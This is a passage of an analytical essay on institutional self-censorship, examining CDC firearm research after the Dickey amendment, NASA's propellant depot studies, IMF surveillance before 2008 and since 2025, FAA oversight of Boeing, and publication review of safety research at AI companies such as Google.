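The changes that followed were small and mostly administrative. The CDC's violence division had named firearms in its standard call for grant proposals since at least 1995, but stopped after 2001. The agency let questions about guns drop out of a national health survey after 2004. Sue Binder, Rosenberg's successor, said that outside researchers generally sensed that the CDC was less likely to fund firearm work, which probably deterred some from applying. The New York Times reported in 2011 that the CDC asked researchers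 it funded to notify it before they published anything involving firearms, and then told the NRA. A CDC spokesman called this a courtesy, but it would also have reminded young researchers that the NRA was watching their work.

James Mercy, a long-serving CDC researcher, gave perhaps the clearest account in this case of experts anticipating punishment. In a 2012 interview for *Access Denied*, he said that staff and leaders broadly understood that being "too out-front on firearm injuries" endangered the money for violence research, for injury research and for the CDC as a whole. An expert who cares about colleagues is easy to silence when the penalty would fall on the whole office. Mercy and Rosenberg's accounts call for some caution because they were talking to a campaign group that wanted the research revived, but both men were describing timidity at their own institution, which they seem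 unlikely to have invented.

Some observers blame the officials more than the law. Physics Today's *Evaluating the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold on science"* (2017) quotes the columnist Michael Hiltzik, who condemned "a succession of pusillanimous CDC directors" for dropping the whole field because that was the safest course. MPR News' *How the NRA worked to stifle gun violence research* (2018) reports that the health secretary, Alex Azar, told Congress in February 2018 that the amendment barred advocacy but not research. Both men were right about the amendment's text. The CDC's silence went further than the law required, which is why the case counts as self-censorship. But the officials' fear wasn't necessarily foolish. They had watched Congress take away a sum matching their firearm budget, and a legislator could try to do it again without proving that anyone had broken a rule.

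### Did the research collapse?

The best-documented loss is at the CDC. *Access Denied* used the agency's own figures for spending on firearm injury prevention, adjusted to 2012 dollars.

| Period | Average per year | Change from previous period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1993–1996 | $2,536,252 | |
| 1997–2000 | $1,150,140 | −55% |
| 2001–2004 | $966,640 | −16% |
| 2005–2008 | $561,365 | −42% |
| 2009–2012 | $102,997 | −82% |

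The injury centre's spending fell 96% from the first period to the last. The centre kept spending more than a million dollars a year at first, and then less and less, whereas obeying a ban would have taken spending to zero in 1997. One would expect a slow decline like this if officials let old projects finish and hesitated to start new ones, although shifting priorities could produce a similar decline.

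Claims about the wider scientific literature are less reliable. One widely repeated claim is that publications on gun violence fell by 64% between 1998 and 2012. The figure comes from a count by Ted Alcorn, who worked for Everytown for Gun Safety, an advocacy group. The group's *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016) presented it as a fall in the number of articles. HuffPost first reported a 64% fall in spending, then corrected this to a fall in publications. But the interview *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period* makes clear that Alcorn measured the share of all research that concerned gun violence.

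*Access Denied* contains the same slip. Its researchers searched a large database of journals and found 4,279 candidate articles. Two people independently checked each one, which left 1,539 about firearms and violence, crime or safety in the United States. These articles' share of academic publishing fell by 60% from 1996 to 2010, but the report's summary described this as a 60% fall in publishing on the subject.

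Lott caught the error, and his own counts show how much it matters. He found that the number of medical journal articles on firearms was roughly flat between 1996 and 2012, while medical articles of all kinds increased by 133%. The share about firearms therefore fell to about 1/2.33, or 43%, of what it was. That 57% drop is close to both of the advocates' figures. The databases and years differ, so the match isn't exact, but the two sides seem to be describing much the same thing.

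Whether a flat number of publications shows damage depends on what would have happened without the amendment. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (2013), Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues compared research on firearms in young people with research on other leading causes of death in the same age group, before and after the amendment. This comparison accounts for the general growth of science, which a raw count of firearm articles can't do. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* cites it as evidence that gun research was small both in absolute terms and relative to the harm guns do. But the comparison can't rule out some other change that affected only guns. According to figures in *Access Denied*, gun murders fell from 17,746 in 1991 to 10,801 in 2000, which could have made the subject less attractive to researchers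 regardless of what Congress did.

*Temporal trend* finds a decade-long decline that began in the late 1990s or early 2000s across the clinical, life and social sciences. The timing is consistent with a chilling effect that worked through grants, since a study that lost its funding in 1997 would otherwise have appeared several years later, but the fall in murders would explain the timing about equally well.

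Lott also argues that the CDC's money could never have mattered much, because only 3.2% of the firearm papers published from 1992 to 2013 reported federal funding. He points out that most such work uses data already collected by agencies like the FBI or the CDC, but this reliance on existing data undercuts his conclusion. A salaried professor can keep publishing without a grant, but not on questions that need data the CDC no longer collects. When the agency dropped guns from its health survey, researchers lost state-level figures on gun ownership and storage, a loss that a count of papers wouldn't show. By 2013 the CDC's more detailed system for recording violent deaths covered only 18 states.

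NRA-ILA (2019), the NRA's lobbying arm, denied that the field had been neglected. Its main evidence was that a RAND Corporation review had gone through thousands of studies from 2003 to 2016. But only 62 of them met RAND's criteria for its synthesis of research on gun policy, which NRA-ILA itself called entirely reasonable. Sixty-two studies in fourteen years is not many for a country with over 30,000 gun deaths a year.

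Lott is right that academic research on guns did not collapse after the amendment, contrary to what critics of the NRA have said. His claim that the amendment did no harm is much weaker. The CDC nearly stopped its own gun research, some data disappeared, and the academic literature shrank relative to work on other subjects, probably in part because of the amendment.

### An agency the rule didn't cover

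The amendment applied only to the CDC until 2011, when Congress extended it to the NIH and other health agencies. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, could keep studying guns, and *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (2026) notes that it did so after 1996. It funded 32 firearm studies, worth about $8 million, between 1993 and 1999.

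Yet firearms' share of the institute's social science spending fell from 3% in 1995 to nothing a dozen years later, while its total budget grew fivefold. *Access Denied* quotes Lois Mock, who managed the institute's firearm research until 2008, as saying there was work "we couldn't do because of political reasons". She also said that some data were "purposely not available", which sounds more like obstruction than self-censorship. One manager's recollection doesn't establish why the programme declined, but it is some evidence that a rule aimed at one agency, together with the politics that produced it, can make people cautious in another.

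### The defensive gun use figures

Gun-rights advocates also have a complaint about the CDC. The agency's website used to say that Americans use guns to defend themselves about 60,000 to 2.5 million times a year. In December 2022, Stephen Gutowski's news site The Reload published emails showing that gun-control advocates had pressed the CDC to remove the range, arguing that the top figure was misleading and that opponents of gun laws exploited it. Contacts in government helped the advocates get a meeting with CDC officials. Afterwards, the CDC replaced the numbers with a statement that estimates vary with study design.

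The emails are good evidence that outside pressure led to the change. Replacing a range with a remark that estimates vary is also the kind of softening the hydrologist might resort to. But two of the conditions for self-censorship are in doubt. The 2.5 million figure comes from a 1990s telephone survey that many researchers reject, so CDC staff may have been glad to remove it. And the published emails show no sign that anyone threatened the agency or that its staff feared a penalty. The staff may have given in to people they agreed with, which would be closer to capture.

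Whatever the motive, readers lost something useful. A range that runs from 60,000 to 2.5 million shows at a glance how little anyone knows.

### Clarifying the rule didn't undo it

An official explanation of the amendment did not solve the problem, which suggests that vagueness was only part of it. In January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, President Obama issued a memorandum on what the amendment meant and told the CDC and other health agencies to study the causes of gun violence. The NIH responded with a programme that spent $18 million on 22 projects over three years, though it had let the programme lapse by 2017. The CDC, whose budget Congress still set, did little.

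Lott describes one study that the CDC did publish, in November 2015, on gun crime in Wilmington, Delaware. It found that most of the young men involved had been in trouble as juveniles, and suggested life-skills training, help finding jobs and a form of foster care. None of the measures Lott lists concerns guns. The researchers may have been cautious, or these measures may simply have been the best answer to their question.

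Academics outside government recovered faster. By Lott's count, medical journals published 121 firearm articles in 2013 and 196 in 2014, too soon for the new federal grants to explain the increase. Private foundations had provided money, and Sandy Hook had drawn wide attention to the subject. These researchers evidently could do the work once someone would pay for it, so whatever had held them back was easier to reverse than the CDC's caution.

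Congress itself clarified in 2018 that the CDC could study gun violence but provided no money for it, as the Joint Economic Committee's *Gun Violence* points out. The following year, Congress provided $25 million, to be split between the CDC and the NIH. It renewed the funding in the next four budgets, and Giffords, a gun-control group, credits the total of $125 million with more than 60 research and data projects. Dickey had changed sides by 2012, when he and Rosenberg, by then friends, jointly called for the research to resume. He later told HuffPost that he had regrets.

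The amendment's sponsor, a president, a health secretary and finally Congress all said that research was permissible, but the CDC returned to the subject on a large scale only when Congress funded it. Part of the reason is that research costs money. But the appropriation was also a signal of permission, probably the most believable one available to an agency that had learned caution from a $2.6 million cut.

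The recovery looks fragile. In April 2025, mass layoffs at the health department removed many of the injury centre's staff, including people who worked on violence prevention. Those who lost their jobs had not censored themselves, but those who stayed had to work out what another cut meant.

### Refuelling in orbit

The NASA case concerns propellant depots, which are tanks in orbit where a spacecraft can fill up before travelling to the Moon or an asteroid. Propellant makes up more than 70% of such a mission's mass. A space agency can launch it all at once on a very large rocket, or send it in batches on smaller commercial rockets and store it in a depot.

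This was a respectable idea, and Boeing engineers helped to promote it. Zegler, Bienhoff and colleagues (2009) argued that recent technical advances made depots significantly more realistic in the near term. The group included staff of Boeing and United Launch Alliance (ULA), a rocket company that Boeing owns jointly with Lockheed Martin. In May 2010 a senior NASA official presented depots and related technologies as a critical part of the agency's plans that could halve the mass a human Mars mission would need.

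Later that year Congress directed NASA to build a very large rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama runs the programme and Boeing is a main contractor. A working depot would have raised the question of why the country needed the rocket.

NASA engineers studied that question anyway. Keith Cowing, a journalist and former NASA employee, obtained a status report dated July 2011 and published extracts in *Internal NASA Studies Show Cheaper and Faster Alternatives* (2011). According to Cowing, the engineers estimated that missions built around depots would cost tens of billions of dollars less through 2030 than missions built around a heavy rocket and solar-electric propulsion. They thought NASA could reach an asteroid by 2024 on a conservative budget, and afford three or four asteroid missions or four to eight lunar ones. The first item on their list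 of issues was "Congressional language". They also noted that very cold propellants boil away in storage, that nobody had shown crews could transfer them reliably in weightlessness, and that NASA would give up some control.

A second internal study, from November 2011, looked at safety. Depots require more launches and dockings, which create more chances for failure, but the analysts concluded that depots need not add unacceptable risk, because losing a tanker of cheap propellant matters much less than losing a crew. The analysts called their results very preliminary (Cowing 2012, *Internal NASA Studies Still Favor Fuel Depot Architecture*).

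NASA's head, Charles Bolden, had told Congress something different at a hearing on 12 July 2011, nine days before the date on the status report. Representative Dana Rohrabacher asked him how depots compared with a heavy rocket. Bolden said he believed that studies had found depots more expensive, and promised a full answer. More than three months later, Rohrabacher, who favoured commercial rockets, complained in SpaceNews that no analysis had arrived.

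NASA had a comparison that bore directly on a project costing billions, and the public learned of it through a leak. Fear may explain why NASA hadn't published it. Another explanation is that NASA's leaders honestly doubted a preliminary estimate that depended on technology nobody had flown. Outsiders had doubts too, and an article in The Space Review called the details of propellant transfer "still vague and problematic". A third is that Congress had already chosen the rocket by law, so the agency had little reason to publicize a rival. This third explanation best fits the engineers' mention of "Congressional language" at the top of a slide, because people who are afraid to mention an obstacle don't usually display it so prominently.

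### The senator's call

The claim that somebody actively silenced work on depots became public in August 2019, when Eric Berger reported it in Ars Technica. The only named witness is George Sowers, a former senior ULA executive who had worked on depots at the company. By this account, Senator Shelby, who championed the SLS and had great influence over NASA's budget, let the agency know that he would cancel its space technology programme if he heard any more about depots. Sowers also said that Boeing was furious and tried to get him fired after ULA published papers on how depots could support human exploration with existing rockets. He said ULA's chief executive protected him, but its staff could no longer say "the 'd' word" (depot) out loud.

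If this account is accurate, it combines two of the signals. NASA received a private threat against an entire programme, most of which had nothing to do with depots, and ULA's engineers saw what could happen to a colleague who published. The ban at ULA would be ordered suppression, but a NASA engineer who heard about the threat and quietly left depots out of the next briefing would be censoring herself.

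Sowers had first-hand knowledge of events at ULA, but he worked outside NASA, so anything he knew of a senator's message to the agency was probably second-hand. He also had a stake in the story because he had advocated the technology that lost. No recording, letter or second named witness has confirmed either the threat to NASA or the attempt to have him fired. In a 2011 post, Cowing wrote that a "slow-motion purge" was under way at NASA against people who thought beyond the SLS, but he named no one who had lost a job.

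The threat would at least have been believable. Fortune (2016) reported that $189 million of a proposed $687 million for NASA's space technology programme was subject to earmarks, one of which seemed designed to favour companies in Shelby's home region. A senator who could control the programme's spending in such detail could plausibly threaten all of it. Shelby's office defended his support for the rocket in general terms, telling the Huntsville Times that he "makes no apologies for fighting to advance America's lead in human space flight", according to NASA's *Shelby Does Not Apologize For Promoting SLS Budget*. The statement did not address depots or any threat.

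Some work on depots continued, and so did some use of the word. In August 2011 NASA chose four companies to develop concepts for storing and transferring very cold propellants in space, which is most of what a depot does. The next month it picked Boeing to build experimental tanks for the same purpose. A later conference paper by Perrin, a contractor, discusses "fuel depot architectures" by name, and NASA's Marshall center, the home of the SLS, filed it. If NASA did ban the word, the ban was applied inconsistently or faded over time.

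The depot disappeared as an official alternative to the big rocket for most of a decade. The idea returned indirectly when NASA hired SpaceX in 2021 and Blue Origin in 2023 to build lunar landers that need refuelling in space. By then the SLS was too far along for a comparison with depots to threaten it much. NASA's budget request for 2027 includes $1.495 billion for the rocket, 14.3% more than the year before, according to the House Science Committee.

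## How silence spreads through managers and reviewers

In most offices, a finding goes through a manager, reviewers and a final meeting before it reaches outsiders, and people at each stage can soften it a little. A strong warning can then become a remark nobody would act on, even though no single person removed the warning.

### Four reasonable people

Suppose the hydrologist submits her draft after all, with the 1 in 50 figure and advice to the county to delay the housing.

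1. She expects her section head to balk at the advice about housing, so she deletes it before he sees it. She hopes this will protect the number, which matters more to her.
2. The section head believes the number. But he needs the senator's committee to pay for next year's river gauges, and without gauges nobody can estimate anything. He changes "1 in 50" to "higher than the published estimate" and puts it after two paragraphs about levees in good condition.
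3. A reviewer from another division receives the report three days before the deadline. She wonders how much higher, but finding out would mean redoing a chapter and missing the date, and the sentence in front of her is true. She asks for a footnote about methods.
4. At the final meeting, the senator's aide objects to "higher". The director offers "may be somewhat higher", the aide accepts, and both feel they have compromised.

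All four have a decent reason. The section head may be right that the gauges will save more lives than one blunt sentence. But each person weighs a small loss of clarity against a larger harm to themselves or the office, so nobody ever decides to replace "1 in 50" with "may be somewhat higher". The section head also doesn't know that the hydrologist has already cut the draft, so between them they weaken it twice for the same senator.

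Only the section head is clearly censoring himself in the sense used here. The hydrologist comes close, by guessing what a manager will guess about the senator. The reviewer ran out of time, and the director gave in to a spoken objection. An investigator who looked only for fear would miss much of the lost analysis.

These losses compound. If each of the four passes on a serious warning intact 80% of the time, independently of the others, the warning gets through all four only 41% of the time. Suppose a levee initially has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and the planner hears no warning. If only the hydrologist could have stopped one, the chance of a flaw falls to 8%, but if any of the four could have, it falls only to 20%. A planner who considers only the hydrologist will therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

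### What the IMF told its members before 2008

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in trouble and reviews the economies of all its members, which it calls surveillance. For each country, a team led by a mission chief visits, talks to the finance ministry and central bank, and writes a report for the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments. Those governments therefore own the institution that assesses them. Votes depend on financial contributions, and GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* puts the US share of the vote at roughly 16%, enough to block major decisions, which need 85%.

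*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, gives the fullest account of how this arrangement worked before the financial crisis. The office, which operates independently of the IMF's management, studied the years 2004 to 2007 and concluded that the IMF had given few clear warnings. Staff had praised the light regulation that let American finance innovate quickly, and had recommended the US and British approaches to other rich countries. In April 2007, a few months before credit markets seized up, the IMF was still forecasting strong world growth. It stressed the danger of a sudden fall in the dollar above all other dangers, but investors bought dollars for safety when the crisis came.

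Some people inside the IMF foresaw much of the 2008 financial crisis. In August 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, told a conference organised by the US Federal Reserve that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF posted the speech on its website but did not follow it up. When the evaluators asked why, people most often answered that colleagues had thought such a crisis improbable. Some said that others at the IMF had objected to Rajan taking the lead on finance. The IMF also did not follow up the work of a team of its financial experts who described in 2006 how falling house prices could spread losses to banks in several countries through mortgage securities.

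Internal reviewers objected too. One department warned in autumn 2005 that the truly damaging bubbles last long enough for almost every institution to start believing in a "new paradigm". Most staff reviewers and many Board members doubted the 2006 conclusion that financial innovation was making banks more resilient. So in this case people often did voice warnings, but the warnings didn't make it into the headline messages, which stayed optimistic.

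### A warning on its way up

The evaluators read internal documents and held interviews, focus groups and workshops with staff, managers, Board members, government officials and people at other international institutions. They did not report the number of interviews in their methods section. They compared sources and discarded outlying views unless they found further support for them. The levee story follows the pattern they described.

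Junior economists had good reasons to agree with everyone else. Several senior staff members felt that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, while nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. These are the incentives in Prendergast's model of yes men. High turnover made the problem worse because it led to many first missions, and economists felt uncomfortable raising difficult issues on their first mission to a country with a large financial system.

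Managers of the regional departments had to maintain good relationships with national officials, because missions depend on them for meetings and data. The big central banks knew far more about their own countries' banks than visiting IMF staff did. Staff described analytical work that served to justify the authorities' policies, and attributed it to a wish to stay on good terms with them. Many economists also doubted that the IMF's top management would support them in a dispute with a large country.

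IMF teams also had a legitimate reason to soften their warnings. A public warning from the IMF can cause the panic it warns about, so teams sometimes delivered their most sensitive messages in private conversation. Some officials who received these messages later admitted that they couldn't remember what the team had said. The mission's concluding statement was the only written version of its views.

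Other departments reviewed country reports late in the process, when the country team had already settled its views and had little time to change anything. Teams made minimal changes in response. The final discussions with the government came next, and one staff member who had worked on a large country said that these meetings "were really just negotiation sessions on language".

Officials who received the reports complained of a "laundry list of warnings, with no prioritization". The reports gave the good news first and then the risks, without probabilities or any sense of urgency. Many officials admitted that they had time to read only the executive summaries of the IMF's flagship publications, so a risk that remained as one item in a long list effectively went unnoticed.

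### What the staff survey can show

One regional department, whose countries were among the worst affected, surveyed its own staff in October 2009. The evaluators published these highlights.

| Topic | Staff response |
| --- | --- |
| Work on vulnerabilities and crisis risks should be a priority | 98% called it important or very important |
| "Your ideas and opinions are considered and listened to" | Just under half agreed |
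| The department gets its voice heard when other departments' papers are under review | Fewer than a third agreed |
| Economists learn enough from colleagues on other country teams | One-fifth agreed |
| Poor incentives hinder work that compares countries | About 85% agreed |
| Department managers failed to provide the intellectual leadership the job required | Well over half agreed |

The evaluators don't say how many people answered. The survey also took place a year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when respondents had reason to favour work on crisis risks and to blame their managers. The share giving the same answer in 2006 would probably have been lower than 98%.

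These percentages are better evidence that reports were held up inside the institution than that staff feared anyone outside it, because none of them measures fear of a member government. That fear appears only in written comments. One respondent complained of "no courage to take on countries, especially G7", the group of large rich economies, and another wanted less pressure to keep the authorities happy.

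### What staff believed about the largest shareholders

The evaluators concluded that self-censorship "appeared to be a significant factor" even without overt political pressure. In interviews, many staff members said they could criticize the largest shareholders' policies only up to a point, and that they expected management to side with the government if there was a disagreement.

The evaluation's final report quotes "you're owned by these governments" as part of what many staff believed. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Wagner 2010), a background paper that shares the evaluation's title, attributes the quotation to one former senior staff member. The evaluators say they chose quotations that reflected broadly shared views, so it may well be representative, but it shouldn't count as testimony from many people.

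Governments sometimes asked the IMF to replace a mission chief or another member of a team, and Wagner notes that some mission chiefs had reportedly lost their assignments this way. There were few such cases, and the evaluators acknowledged that a government might have a fair reason, such as a poor match of skills. But staff across the IMF knew about the cases, so even an economist who had never received a complaint could work out what might prompt one.

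Officials in some large advanced economies pushed teams hard to tone down criticism. Staff who worked on the United States reported no overt pressure, yet their reports were some of the most reassuring. They may have softened their reports because they expected Washington to object, as Friedrich's idea of anticipated reactions would predict, or they may have agreed with Washington.

### Fear or belief?

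The IMF was blunter with smaller and poorer countries. It clearly warned emerging markets about overheating, credit booms and risky financial practices, but usually did not warn rich countries with similar weaknesses. Officials noticed the difference, and in an earlier survey by the same office, 86% of respondents from large emerging markets said surveillance served the interests of the largest shareholders.

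As in Crenson's comparison of Gary with East Chicago, the problems were much the same but the parties responsible differed in power. But IMF economists also tended to believe that crises happened in emerging markets and that rich countries' regulators would cope, and an economist who believed this would write the same two reports as one who was afraid.

Iceland helps to tell them apart, because it was rich but had very little influence at the IMF. The IMF's 2006 mission found its financial system relatively robust, and in 2007 an internal task force cited the work on Iceland as an example of good analysis. Iceland's big banks collapsed in October 2008, and fear of a powerful shareholder can't explain the IMF's mistake.

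The IMF's advice to other rich countries is also hard to attribute to fear. An economist who privately doubted American regulation could have kept quiet about it in Washington, but had no need to recommend it to other countries. The IMF's confidential briefings to its Board largely matched its public statements, though this is weaker evidence of sincerity because the Board is made up of governments' representatives.

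The evaluators similarly put analytical weaknesses at the core of the failure, especially groupthink among close-knit macroeconomists and "intellectual capture" by central banks whose expertise the staff held in awe. Wagner ranked organisational obstacles second, internal governance third and political constraints last, but noted that this ranking was subjective. The final report states that political constraints were not a major factor, "with the possible exception of self-censorship".

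That seems about right for the typical economist, who had no alarming draft to withhold, but it may understate how much fear mattered to the institution. The evaluators classed some fears under governance, including the worry that management would not defend staff against a large country. Fear can also sustain groupthink. If the few people with doubts keep them to themselves, their colleagues see only agreement and have less reason to reconsider.

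### How the IMF replied

In their formal reply, published with the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's evaluation, the staff accepted that the IMF had failed to warn of the crisis but disputed the explanation. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". In their view, economists had considered contrary opinions, weighed them against a much larger body of mainstream evidence, and got it wrong. Most outside financial experts had missed the crisis too.

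The staff also thought the evaluators had dismissed the lack of data too quickly. Without figures on the risks that banks kept off their balance sheets, nobody could tell whether new financial products were spreading risk or concentrating it. This is a fair point, but as the evaluators pointed out, the IMF had praised those products despite the same lack of data.

The staff conceded more about the fear of governments. They called the difficulty of speaking "truth to power" a valid issue, though an exceedingly hard one for any international agency. They thought the IMF should at least be candid in private when a public warning might frighten markets. Private warnings would help only if someone wrote them down, because some officials remembered little of earlier ones.

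The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often towards emphasising risks in the most important economies. The staff's strongest objection was that this could encourage routine lists of dangers, which readers would learn to ignore. A number of Board members shared the concern, according to the chairman's summary that the IMF Independent Evaluation Office published. The complaint about laundry lists suggests that the IMF already had this problem. An economist can use a long list to avoid blame for missing a crisis, or to obscure an important risk out of fear of a government.

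In a statement published by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the managing director called the failure "a humbling fact" and broadly endorsed the recommendations. He suggested letting outside experts, including known dissenters, comment on staff reports before the Board discussed them.

### An old problem

In June 2011, a few months after the crisis evaluation, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported on the IMF's research and found a widespread view among staff that findings had to agree with current IMF policies, even in working papers and other academic-style research. Governments and other readers saw the work as "message-driven". The Board found this perception worrisome, according to *The Acting Chair’s Summing Up* (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, 2011). Three years later, *Recurring Issues from a decade of evaluation* (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, 2014) still listed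 departments working in isolation and uneven treatment of countries as problems.

Reviewers had made the same complaints long before the crisis. A 1995 review of the IMF's work on Mexico concluded that the IMF's culture did not encourage frank discussion of risks. In 1999 outside evaluators urged the Board and management to make clear that they would support staff who gave frank advice. After 2008 the IMF did change one step in the process by having departments discuss short policy notes earlier, before a team's views had hardened. When the evaluators reported, it was too soon to know if this worked.

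Staff may also have overestimated how much some governments disliked criticism. An official from a large advanced economy, quoted in an earlier evaluation, thought mission chiefs were too ready to tone down their conclusions, according to *IMF still failing to connect with member countries* (2010), an article by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for changes at the IMF. One official is weak evidence, and it is easier to welcome candour in an interview than in a final meeting.

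### Has US pressure changed the IMF's analysis since 2025?

In April 2025 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, accused the IMF of "mission creep" into climate change, gender and social issues. The IMF scaled back work on several of those subjects, and a year later Bessent said, "I think we are very aligned now." GZERO Media also reports that the IMF appointed Bessent's former chief of staff, Daniel Katz, to its second-highest post and decided to merge its climate and gender units into a broader department.

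Most of this is a large shareholder openly changing an institution's agenda, which is more like Congress choosing NASA's rocket than an economist hiding a draft. The closest thing to testimony about self-censorship is a Guardian story that Mother Jones ran as *Don't Mention Climate* (2026). In it, senior staff at several international finance and development institutions said people at a senior level were "self-censoring" and removing the term "climate" from reports and projects. The story doesn't single out IMF economists, and GZERO Media attributes the self-censorship to member countries instead.

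The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the IMF had been about to announce Ricardo Reis, a professor at the London School of Economics, as its chief economist, but changed course because he had criticised President Trump's tariffs. *Ricardo Reis and the IMF?* (Cowen, 2026) quotes the opening of the story, which cites three people familiar with the matter. Julie Kozack, the IMF's communications director, denied the report and said that the IMF does not exclude candidates over their academic research, even when it criticises a member's policies, according to Jornal Económico's *FMI nega ter afastado Ricardo Reis por críticas à política económica* (2026).

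The job went to Silvana Tenreyro, who had also warned that tariffs would harm growth, though less vocally. If the newspaper's sources are right, the lesson for an ambitious economist is to keep such opinions quiet rather than change them. Staff had other warnings too. El Cronista's *Polémica en el FMI*, a Spanish version of the story, reports that Trump had urged the head of Goldman Sachs to dismiss the bank's chief economist after he criticised tariffs. Kevin Hassett, a Trump adviser, had said that economists at the New York Federal Reserve should be "disciplined" for a report on who was paying for the tariffs, though he later partly qualified the remark.

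Yet the IMF has continued to criticise US policy in public, much more bluntly than it treated American finance in 2006. In its annual review of the American economy, released in February 2026, it estimated that tariffs would add about half a percentage point to consumer prices by early that year and reduce output. Mint's *US should shift gears on economic policy, International Monetary Fund says* reports that the IMF proposed replacing the tariffs with a consumption tax and expected public debt to reach 140% of national income by 2031. The Straits Times' *IMF says tariff uncertainty risks hampering ‘buoyant’ US economy* reports that the IMF also used the review to warn against damaging budget cuts at agencies that collect data and taxes.

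The review uses tactful language, such as presenting its alternative policies as a better way to achieve the administration's own goals. That may be softening, or it may be sensible persuasion. Someone would have to compare the drafts with the published text to find out. Criticising tariffs is also relatively safe for an economist's reputation, since most of the profession agrees.

The pressure continued in October 2026, when the IMF called on the United States to reduce spending. A counselor to Bessent responded by recalling "how messy their forecasts have been in the past", according to International Business Times' *The IMF Called on the U.S. to Reduce Spending. Washington Pushed Back* (2026). The Treasury has also demanded more analysis of how exchange rates and other countries' non-market policies contribute to trade imbalances, and Bessent said that the IMF must use its voice on the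 issue "or risk being sidelined", as *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports.

Economists who think the evidence on those policies is weak now have a reason not to say so. Such demands have also done harm before. Many staff and officials told Wagner that politics had influenced the IMF's intense focus on global imbalances before 2008, which took attention away from the banks.

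### When experts object and lose: the FAA and Boeing

At the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new airliners as safe, some technical staff objected plainly and their managers overruled them. The best-known account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the Boeing 737 MAX after crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

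The committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists. On the MAX, specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. Managers accepted Boeing's argument that a redesign was impractical so late in development. On the 787, specialists rejected Boeing's decision to remove some of the lightning protection from the wings. Managers overruled them after Boeing appealed. By then, Boeing had already built about 40 aircraft with the change.

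These specialists did not censor themselves, and the committee could reconstruct what happened in large part because they had put their objections in writing. But their colleagues could see that the objections were overruled, and openly overruling some people can lead others to stay silent later.

The FAA's specialists failed to catch the fault in MCAS because they lacked the information to find it, not because they were afraid to report it. Boeing had not told key FAA staff how powerful the software had become. The company also had results from a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the software activating by mistake, and found the outcome catastrophic.

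Part of the problem lay with the Boeing employees who carry out certification work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 internal company survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Their position is unusual because Boeing, a powerful outsider to the FAA, is their employer.

A safety-culture survey of FAA staff became public in August 2020. Many respondents believed that senior leaders cared too much about industry's business goals and did not have to answer for their safety decisions. These responses are evidence of mistrust and of some expectation that managers would overrule staff, but they don't measure how many objections people kept to themselves. Responding to the House report, the FAA said it was committed to working with the committee on improvements and had already begun changes in response to its own and independent reviews.

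In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it, and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees' work. The law also required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, a month after the cover over an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. It found a disconnect on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company. It also found that some employees still doubted they could report a concern without retaliation.

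## Publication review inside AI companies

Safety researchers at AI companies study products that their employer sells, and their papers must pass publication review, the company's internal approval process, before anyone outside can read them. Their position is much like the hydrologist's would be if she worked for the firm building the houses. She would still think the levee has a 1 in 50 chance of failing in a given year, but the company that would lose money from that estimate would pay her salary, own her data and decide whether she may publish.

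The parallel with the CDC or the IMF is only partial, because the person who stops an AI researcher's paper is usually a manager in the same company. Outsiders influence the decision indirectly. The manager may be thinking of a regulator who could open an investigation, a lawyer who could read the paper aloud in court, a customer, a rival or a government. The company anticipates the outsider's reaction, and the researcher anticipates the company's. But if a manager holds back a paper only to keep a new technique from competitors, that is ordinary business secrecy, because the manager isn't afraid of a penalty.

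### What reviewers look for

Google's review process became unusually visible in 2020, when reporters saw internal web pages and spoke to researchers. The standard review already checked papers for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reports that Google added a review for "sensitive topics" that year. The company asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. A longer version of the story, Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), lists many more topics, including bias in Google's own services, China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, insurance, telecoms, location data, religion, self-driving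 vehicles and content recommendation systems.

Google declined to comment, so its reasons for listing each topic have to be inferred, though this is often easy. Governments care what a large American company publishes about them. Regulators and litigants are interested in bias and location data. Oil companies, insurers and telecoms firms buy computing services, and Google's parent company runs a self-driving car business. The Reuters reporters, Dave and Dastin, quote an internal page that justified the policy on the grounds that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Google's policy made anticipating outside reactions a formal procedure, whereas Friedrich had to infer that British diplomats were anticipating them from what the diplomats didn't do.

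### A positive tone

Reuters found that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. The best documented case involved a study of recommendation systems, the software that services such as YouTube use to choose what each person sees. Shortly before publication in the summer of 2020, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges.

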